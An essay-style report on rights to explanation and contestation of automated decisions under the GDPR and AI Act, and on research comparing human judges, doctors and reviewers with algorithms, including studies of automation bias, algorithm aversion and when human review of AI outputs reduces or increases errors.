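A loan applicant who isn't told that software refused her might take the refusal for a loan officer's considered opinion and not realize there is something to question. If software alone decides, the GDPR requires the bank to tell her so, describe the logic in meaningful terms and state the likely consequences. The duty is less certain once a person takes part in the decision. Ellen Lefley of the law reform charity JUSTICE told the UK committee that people have no matching right to know when AI feeds into a process with a human in it. She added that in policing, nobody has to tell an arrested person whether a facial recognition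 tool contributed to the case against them.

With an explanation, the person affected can see what to correct or dispute. The leading ruling is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which began when a mobile operator refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The agency that produced the assessment told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it supplied suggested she was creditworthy, although the operator had refused her because the assessment found she was not.

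The CJEU held that she had a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The agency must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. A formula or a detailed account of every step wouldn't satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The car loan applicant might learn that she would have passed with €300 more in monthly income, or that the agency had recorded a previous tenant's debt as hers, and she could act on either.

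Such an answer has limits, because many different changes might have reversed the refusal and a bank can choose to mention the least embarrassing one. Another problem, raised in a Data Protection Report commentary, is that even the developers of a black-box model may be unable to trace how it works. The CJEU ruled that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining, so a lender that cannot explain its model may have to use a simpler one.

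Companies also can't refuse outright by invoking trade secrets. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), they must give the material they claim is secret to an authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. This overrides an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would put a trade secret at risk. But the right can be slow to enforce. An Austrian court found in the woman's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later the CJEU was still deciding what the agency had to tell her.

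Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when software did not decide alone. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This would help a loan applicant if a loan officer had signed off on the software's recommendation. It is unclear how much she can use this right before December 2027, when the Act's main duties for high-risk lending systems begin. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

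At a hearing, a loan applicant can give reasons that are missing from the data, such as having missed three payments while in hospital. Article 22 of the GDPR entitles her to give her view and to have a person at the bank intervene. It doesn't entitle her to a loan, and the hearing will help her little if that person can't change the decision.

She can appeal outside the bank by complaining to the data protection authority or going to court. A court may order the bank to comply with the law and compensate her for damage. Few people will do either over a car loan. Lefley knew of only one British court case on police facial recognition, although police use it widely, and attributed this to the time and cost of bringing a claim.

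These rights make up for much of what she loses when consent fails, but they mostly help her overturn a mistake after the refusal, whereas consent would have let her avoid the software.

### Unread notices

Few people read the terms they agree to. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, reports an experiment in which 543 people signed up to an invented social network. Of these, 98 per cent missed clauses that let the company share their data with the US National Security Agency and take their first-born child as payment. If consent to AI means agreeing to another page of terms, it will protect companies from complaints but do little for anyone else.

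The EU's rules on cookies, the small files that websites store on people's devices, illustrate the problem. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, quotes the Commission's aim of limiting "consent fatigue". It wanted people to set their preference once in the browser and websites to obey it. The member states dropped that plan in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that they would let websites skip the consent question for six purposes and make them wait four months after a refusal before asking again. They would also require websites to let people refuse with one click. People would see fewer banners but would still have to answer each website separately.

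Defenders of consent can reply that people don't read notices because companies ask badly. A surgeon asks once, in person, shortly before the operation, and most patients listen. A bank could show applicants a screen with only the question "Do you want our software or a loan officer to decide?", which they could answer without reading forty pages. This works only if companies ask rarely and about things that matter, so the law has to settle minor questions without asking for each person's consent.

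### Harm to people who never agreed

Consent also affects people who did not give it. Suppose a car insurer offers a discount to drivers who let software track them. Careful drivers accept, and the insurer concludes that those who refuse are probably reckless and raises their premiums. Each driver who accepted did so freely, but together they made it expensive for others to refuse. In 2014, the information scientist Solon Barocas and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a related problem they called the "tyranny of the minority". If a few thousand customers share their health records with a lender, it may learn which shopping habits go with illness and can then guess at the health of a customer who has shared only her card payments.

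Individual consent also cannot deal with harm that shows up only across a group. Wong told the committee that automated decisions may each look unbiased and still form a discriminatory pattern together. An applicant who agrees to the software's assessment will rarely be able to see that pattern, and she has no authority to accept it for everyone in her district.

One answer is to let groups decide, as works councils do. JUSTICE has proposed a permanent citizens' panel or assembly to advise on how the police adopt AI. Such a panel could consider people who are not on it, but its members could not consent for anyone else, just as a legislature cannot.

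Medicine deals with the difficulty by requiring more than consent. An ethics committee must approve a drug trial before researchers invite any patients, and it can reject a trial that many patients would have joined. The AI Act follows the same order for real-world tests, which need a market surveillance authority's approval as well as the participants' consent. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the test is generally considered approved.

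## The view that human judgement should give way where machines do better

Some lawyers and economists argue that people also need protection from human judgement, often more urgently than from machines, whereas the views so far all treat human judgement as a protection against machines.

Supporters of this view start from the purpose of rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary detention and guarantees everyone equal protection of the law. Suppose a parole judge refuses to release a prisoner who would never have offended again, and a well-tested program would have released him. He loses months of liberty to a mistake the state could have avoided. If the judge is also harsher on prisoners from one part of town, some of them suffer discrimination as well. On this view, her power to overrule the program protects her authority while harming prisoners.

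*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes a case in which people lost out when human judgement replaced a machine. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. The city went back to having people choose where to dig, and they found defective pipes far less often. The residents had reason for distrust, since officials had earlier assured them that contaminated water was safe. But each dig that found no defective pipe made another household wait longer for a new one.

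### Like cases and different judges

Human decision-makers also disagree with one another. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami's immigration court had a 5 per cent chance of success before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another. A decision that can be a matter of life and death depended heavily on which judge heard the case.

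In an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, 31 US federal judges decided an appeal in a war crimes case. Some judges read about a defendant who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and others about one who mocked the tribunal. The difference was irrelevant to the legal question, but the judges ruled more often for the sympathetic defendant and gave precedent little weight. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same materials to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which followed precedent regardless of the defendant's character. Law students had decided much as GPT-4o did, so Posner and Saran ask whether the model was a better or worse judge than the professionals.

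### Huq's alternative to a human decision

Huq seeks a justification for rights like the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, and concentrates on decisions that states make in large numbers and with good records, such as those on welfare and bail. People always have some part in these decisions, because they choose the data and train the model. A right to a human decision must therefore mean that a person steps in *after* the software has classified someone. Huq asks why that timing should matter.

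Huq concludes that concern for accuracy does not justify a general right to a human decision. The US Constitution doesn't guarantee anyone a correct decision, only procedures that keep errors acceptably rare across all cases, and Huq finds that software will often make fewer errors than most people on tasks that both can perform. Huq also concludes that a person's interest in taking part and giving reasons does not support a general right.

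Another worry is that automation makes it cheaper for the state to use its power. An agency that must pay an officer to read every file will investigate fewer people. Huq has some sympathy with this worry but points out that whether less activity is good depends on what the agency is doing. Huq also doubts that individuals can restrain a powerful agency by each invoking a right in their own case.

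Individual appeals might even add errors. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines that most parents who contest exam grades are wealthy and have children who deserved low marks. If human reviewers give in to them, the grades as a whole become less accurate. Huq would have reviewers examine the tool's overall performance instead of only the cases people complain about.

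Huq's alternative is a right, enforceable in court, to a *well-calibrated machine decision*. The tool must not rely on flawed training data, it must meet the industry's common standards of performance, and it must respect due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical sense of the term, in which a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 of every 100 people with a score of 70 per cent go on to reoffend. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* reads Huq as asking for better decisions from both humans and machines, which would put the Miami judges under the same duty as any software. The proposal is weak in relying on industry standards, which could be low, and Huq leaves most of the detail to later work.

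Huq would also not let software make decisions where nobody has a sound measure of what it is supposed to predict, which critics say is true of teachers' performance. Huq would exclude decisions with an ethical element too, and these include much of what happens at a trial.

### The New York bail study

The best-known evidence for this view comes from bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained an algorithm to predict this from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. They then tested it on cases not used in training.

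They estimated that if the algorithm had chosen whom to jail, the city could have jailed the same number of people with up to 24.7 per cent fewer failures to return, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no more failures. The judges had released almost half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to return.

Jailed defendants can't miss a hearing, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. Suppose judges release young men whose families come to the hearing and jail those who come alone, but the records don't show whose families came. An algorithm trained only on the released men would predict that young men are reliable, and would wrongly recommend releasing the jailed ones too.

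Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial solution. Cases reach New York judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom the most lenient judges had released, all of whose outcomes they knew. They simulated jailing those the algorithm rated riskiest until the share jailed matched a stricter judge's, and found that the algorithm did better than the stricter judges. But this method can only test jailing more people. To estimate the gain from jailing fewer, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records, although they checked how far the results depended on that assumption.

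The 2017 working paper also bears on inconsistency. Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions and concluded that judges respond to "noise", perhaps including a defendant's manner in the courtroom, as if it were useful information. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a later estimate by Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20 per cent of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Most judges could still be predicting reasonably well, so the estimate supports replacing some of their judgements but not necessarily all.

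### Current models against doctors and judges

The bail algorithm could only read a table of facts, but current systems can ask questions and interpret documents. Their largest lead over professionals in recent tests is in medical diagnosis. *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (ICT&health, 2026) describes a comparison that Microsoft's researchers published in the journal *Science* in October 2026. The researchers turned 304 difficult published cases and 325 emergency department records into interactive exercises, in which the doctor or the AI began with limited information about the patient and had to ask for more or order tests. Microsoft's system, which simulates a panel of medical experts, correctly diagnosed 83.2 per cent of the published cases and 80.3 per cent of the emergency cases. Generalist physicians averaged 36.1 and 46.8 per cent.

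In this test, one AI system supplied information from the records, another graded the answers, and nobody examined a patient. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that the doctors weren't specialists working together, as they might on a hard case in a hospital. The doctors who scored 36.1 per cent could consult reference materials. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the research, doctors averaged only 20 per cent, so the gap between the AI and the doctors probably depends a good deal on what help the doctors have.

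A *Science* study from April 2026 came closer to ordinary practice. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), researchers at Harvard Medical School and a Boston hospital took actual cases from the hospital's emergency department and graded diagnoses at three points between a patient's arrival and admission. An OpenAI reasoning model matched the doctors and often outperformed them. The cases were past ones, so the model did not affect the patients' treatment.

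*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann ran on 61 US federal judges. In it, a passenger is severely injured in a car crash, and a court puts her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law doesn't, so the judge must decide which state's law applies. Judges in Wyoming must use the law of the state where the accident happened, while judges in South Dakota must use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived.

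The experimenters created eight versions of the case by varying the court, the place of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic. The human judges reached the legally correct result 52 per cent of the time, while GPT-5 reached it in all 200 runs (25 per version). The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult, so they might do better in a real case, but the gap is very large.

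Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5, but two weaker models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, scored 50 per cent. Posner and Saran also cite work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who put the same legal disputes repeatedly to older models and found that some gave inconsistent answers on up to half of the questions. Software therefore does not automatically treat like cases alike, and a court that wanted to use it for consistency would have to test each new version.

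### What an average means to one person

The prisoner could object that a program's accuracy across thousands of cases doesn't explain why he has to stay in jail. Huq takes this objection seriously and illustrates it with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has evidence that depends on what the screen showed, while the owner, who is out and guesses "blue" from the percentage, lacks such evidence even if the guess is right.

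Huq accepts that evidence like the owner's may be a poor basis for blaming someone, but replies that most state uses of machine learning predict the future rather than establish past facts. That reply works for bail, but less well for the benefits office if it stops a woman's payments because most claimants with her profile turned out to be cheating. The office is then penalising her for what other people did, and would still be doing so if the profile were more accurate.

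However, meeting this objection doesn't require a human decider. An officer who suspects the claimant because of her district makes the same mistake, while software that finds an undeclared salary in her own bank records does not. The objection still supports requiring evidence about her in particular and reasons that she can respond to.

Machines are also getting better at giving reasons. Posner and Saran found GPT-5's written opinions clear and accurate in every case. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians read pairs of diagnostic explanations, one by a human expert and one by an AI system, without knowing which was which. They identified the source correctly in only 26 per cent of 62 trials and rated the AI's text higher, including for how well it justified each possible diagnosis. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced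 its answer, but Posner and Saran point out that judges don't always publish their real reasons either. None of this answers the argument from dignity, which doesn't depend on who decides or explains better.

### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

Solove and Matsumi (2024) respond to the claim that humans decide worse than machines by arguing that automation can change the decision itself. Software often relies too much on what people can count, so an official who uses it to decide a question about someone's life may get an answer to a narrower question. In the New York data, a defendant who missed a bus and one who fled the state would both count as failing to appear. A parole score that predicts new arrests partly predicts where the police patrol, so predicting those arrests more accurately would not bring it closer to measuring crime.

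The car crash experiment raises the same problem more subtly. The law called for the damages cap in 46 per cent of the judges' cases, but they applied it in only 31 per cent. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges wanted a badly injured woman to receive full compensation. They also think that South Dakota's vague standard may have allowed this, in which case some of the "errors" were lawful discretion. A court staffed by GPT-5 would have applied the cap faithfully until somebody removed it. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the real cap in 2019, after the judges had taken part, because it violated the right to a jury trial.

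Developers of an AI judge would therefore have to choose between the law as written and the law as good judges apply it. Greater accuracy cannot settle that choice, so this reply holds however good the machine becomes. The reply also counts against human judges who respond to a defendant's charm, because they too are answering the wrong question.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

Suppose the loan officers at three banks each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of good borrowers, and their mistakes are unrelated. Of 1,000 good borrowers who try all three banks, only about one will get no loan. The banks then adopt the same software, which wrongly refuses 5 per cent. The error rate has halved, but all three banks now refuse the same 50 people. (Real loan officers share prejudices, so their mistakes overlap as well and the true difference would be smaller.)

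Buying from different suppliers might not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports on 92 cases in which a model had wrongly graded an answer on a health benchmark. Three language models grading the same answers repeated the wrong verdict 55.8 per cent of the time, about twice the 27.5 per cent expected if the errors were independent. The models were grading text, not assessing people, so this result only hints at what lenders might see.

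The objection gets weaker as the machine improves. If the shared software wrongly refused only one good borrower in 1,000, it would shut out no more people than the three loan officers did. A shared mistake is also easier to correct once someone finds it, because one repair helps every customer. But until then, the person it affects can't get a different decision elsewhere, which is a reason to keep an independent route of appeal even when the system is very accurate.

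### Choosing the threshold

The bail study shows that a prediction still leaves people much to decide. With the same algorithm, New York could have had far fewer missed hearings or far fewer people in jail, or a smaller improvement in both. The algorithm only ranks defendants by risk, so somebody still has to set the threshold for jail, as with the benefits office's fraud flags. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves say that the gains depend on specifying what a decision should achieve.

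Somebody also has to decide what counts as equal treatment. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 100 defendants, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second would miss court. It flags 50 people in the first group, 30 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 12 of them correctly. In both groups, 60 per cent of its flags are correct, and it catches 60 per cent of those who would miss court. Yet it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people who would attend in the first group, or 40 per cent, and 8 of the 80 in the second, or 10 per cent. Huq notes that equalising one such measure makes another unequal, and that going back to human judges doesn't solve the problem.

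A perfect predictor would remove this conflict, because it would flag nobody wrongly, but people would still disagree about what to do with its predictions. From January 2020, New York let most people charged with non-violent offences go home without bail, whatever their predicted risk. Yale Scientific quotes Julia Dressel, who has studied risk scores, in support: "We shouldn't sacrifice anyone's liberty until they've had a fair trial". Legislators have since narrowed the reform. Better machines wouldn't remove the need for such choices, but a legislature should make them, and the need for them doesn't show that a judge should overrule an accurate algorithm in a particular case.

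## Whether human reviewers correct the machine's errors

A judge's power to overrule an accurate algorithm helps defendants only if her overrides correct more mistakes than they introduce. The same is true wherever a person checks a system's output case by case, and simple arithmetic shows how hard that condition is to meet.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a benefits office uses software to decide 10,000 claims, and an officer reviews every decision. The software gets a share *e* of the claims wrong. The officer corrects a share *d* of those errors, but she also wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct decisions. After her review, the error rate is

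e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term covers the errors she misses and the second covers the errors she introduces.

Suppose a reviewer checks software's decisions on 10,000 claims, correcting 40 per cent of the wrong decisions and mistakenly overturning 2 per cent of the correct ones. If the software errs in 5 per cent of claims, it makes 500 mistakes. She corrects 200 of them but adds 190 of her own, so her reviews reduce the total only from 500 to 490, or 4.9 per cent of claims. If the software errs in only 1 per cent of claims, she corrects 40 of its 100 mistakes and adds 198. About 2.6 per cent of claimants then get a wrong decision, compared with 1 per cent without her review.

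Review lowers the error rate only if the errors it removes, *ed*, outnumber those it adds, (1 − *e*)*f*. Dividing both by *ef* gives the condition

d/f > (1 − e)/e

The left side describes the reviewer, and for this officer it is 20. The right side, which she must exceed to be useful, describes the system. It is 19 when the software errs in 5 per cent of claims, 99 when it errs in 1 per cent, and 999 when it errs in 0.1 per cent. If she still caught 40 per cent of errors, she would be useful at a 1 per cent error rate only if she wrongly overturned no more than about one correct decision in 250.

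Better systems are therefore harder to oversee case by case, even if the reviewer remains as good at spotting errors as she was. She may also get worse at it as errors become rarer. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer who sees few errors can try to compensate by being more suspicious, but she will then probably overturn more correct decisions too.

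The same condition is easy to meet when a system is usually wrong. In the earlier fraud example, about 86 of every 100 people flagged had done nothing wrong, so almost any officer who read the files would improve on the system's accuracy.

The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the required ratio falls to a tenth of its value, and the officer's ratio of 20 is enough even at an error rate of 1 per cent. A hospital could therefore have good reason to keep a reviewer who increases the total number of mistakes, if she prevents a few missed cancers while causing many unnecessary second scans. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accordingly judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, not by the number of errors.

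### Deference and distrust

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, lowers *d*. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two forms. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. In an error of commission, she acts on a wrong recommendation without considering the evidence against it. In both cases she relies on the output instead of looking for herself. This saves effort and usually does no harm if the system is usually right, so she gets little warning that she has stopped checking. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify.

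Some deference is sensible. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that someone less accurate than the AI can improve by always following it, which raises the question of why a person should take part at all. In the formula, a reviewer who always follows the AI has a *d* and an *f* of zero, so the error rate remains exactly *e* even though the office pays her salary.

The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, raises *f*. People who have seen a system make a mistake may stop using it even though it still does better than they do. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that automation bias is more likely in diagnosis, where a correct answer already exists, and aversion in forecasting, where even a very good system is often wrong.

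The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured automation bias. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had prepared. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The experiment shows how radiologists respond to bad advice but not how many patients it would harm in practice, because few hospitals would use a product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time.

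Experience protected readers more against the AI's errors in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63.3 to 23.3 per cent. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63.3 per cent. However, each group had so few readers that one expert who accepted the false alarms could have changed the result.

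A reviewer who recognises the right answer doesn't always act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 residents read breast images with risk estimates from a language model. When the estimate was wrong but the resident still chose the right diagnostic category, the resident changed the treatment plan to fit the estimate in 19.4 per cent of cases. An employer who checked only whether reviewers could spot errors would miss these changes.

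### Combining people and machines

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI and the two together performed. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

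The result of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from the same research team. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI again 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people know when to trust themselves only if they are good at the task.

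Wilson and colleagues conclude from this that improving a model may make the combined decisions worse. The data don't quite support that, because a better model could still raise the combined score, even if that score falls further behind the model's own. A better model does reduce the reviewer's chance of adding anything. Most of the experiments also predate current language models, and some used students or paid online workers, who have less at stake than a benefits officer.

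### Screeners and judges who overrode risk scores

Officials in real offices have sometimes done better. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare screeners a tool that scored each reported family's risk from 1 to 20. The screeners decided which reports to investigate. A glitch sometimes made the tool show the wrong score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the scores the screeners saw with the ones they should have seen.

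The screeners corrected for many of the errors without knowing about the glitch. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30 per cent of the others. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate families with the highest scores. They investigated 66 per cent of the families the tool put in that category, and 57 per cent of those it put there by mistake, though some of those may have needed a visit for other reasons.

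The screeners were well placed to catch this kind of error. They could hear the caller's account and look up the county's records, which still held the correct information, and they had learned to do the job without the tool. The error was also detectable because the score conflicted with those records. When a system has the right data but predicts badly, there may be no such conflict.

A randomised trial, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), supports the more hopeful view. It covered 4,681 reports to a child protection agency whose workers met in teams of about five. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a risk score. Children in that group later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated no more families than before. The workers did not simply follow the score. Notes of their discussions suggest that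 having the score freed them to consider what had recently changed in a family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to calculate this rather than test it, because the agency could not legally or practically let software decide alone.

Bail judges perform much worse in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023). *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* covers a large American city where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. Judges rejected 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). A lenient judge will see more missed hearings and new arrests than a strict one, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by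 releasing the same share of defendants.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done no worse by overriding at random. A reviewer who overrides at random has equal *d* and *f*, so she improves decisions only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

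The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges said they gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges became stricter after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Both groups had information the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges used it well, and a rule that gives every judge the same power to override does not account for this difference.

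Recommendations can also influence judges separately from the predictions behind them. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that Kentucky judges changed their bail decisions when the state added recommendations to the risk predictions, although the predictions stayed the same.

### Discrimination in hiring and lending

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, human overseers are expected to protect fundamental rights. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether they do. The researchers recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with AI advice. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed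 sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

One AI system ignored gender and nationality, while the other favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had and warned those with the second that following it could lead them to discriminate. Participants followed the two systems equally often.

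Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. The fair system removed that bias, while the discriminatory one turned it into a bias against women and also produced a bias against Italians. The fair system did not remove bias by nationality, because people kept acting on their own preferences.

Participants often overrode the AI. Even when it rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion. But participants were no more likely to override the advice when it was discriminatory, the only case in which overriding it would have protected anyone.

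The payments may have encouraged this, since they rewarded picking strong performers and did not penalise discrimination. But employers create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

### Doctors and language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons and references, so a wrong answer may be more persuasive than a wrong score. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included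 how to evaluate AI output critically. About 70 per cent of the doctors chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

After statistical adjustment, doctors who received the planted errors scored 14 percentage points lower than doctors who received error-free advice. Only half of the misled doctors' cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. Because the comparison group also had AI advice, the trial doesn't show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have with no AI. It also doesn't show whether the training helped, because every doctor received it.

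*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors on multiple-choice questions. The doctors first answered unaided, then could change their answers after seeing the answer and cited sources given by CORA, a language-model assistant. Accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

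The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, so *e* in the formula was 12.5 per cent. The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of those 92, so *d* was about 34 per cent. They ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, so *f* was about 10 per cent. The ratio of *d* to *f* was a little over 3, short of the 7 they needed. CORA helped the doctors a great deal, but their final error rate was 17.4 per cent, so they would have made fewer mistakes by accepting all of its answers.

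Citations made the doctors' trust both more useful and more dangerous. When CORA was wrong and a doctor had initially been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged whether a citation gave support, so some may have found the wrong answer convincing and then read the citation generously.

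Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial of 50 physicians, published in 2024. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could have been due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Later trials found larger benefits. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either case.

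### Loss of skill

A reviewer may also get worse at catching errors if she rarely does the work herself. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also covers. The doctors had begun to use AI that highlights possible growths during the examination. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of cases before the AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards.

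That is a large fall for a test meant to prevent cancer, but the study was observational. It compared two periods and had no control group of doctors who never used AI, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the difference.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the period and 27.2 per cent after it, a difference well within chance. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 per cent before to 39.5 per cent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, there was no lasting gain or loss.

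The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Polish figures imply that the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 27 per cent. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a larger growth to a modest rise. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk that nobody has measured well, and neither study lasted long enough to show what happens to doctors who train with AI from the start.

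### What helps, and how good the evidence is

The most common advice is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the output. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that designs which made people think first reduced over-reliance on wrong advice more than showing them an explanation did, though people liked the most effective designs least. But CORA's doctors all committed to an answer first and still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. An early answer also gives the employer a record of what the reviewer thought before the machine influenced her.

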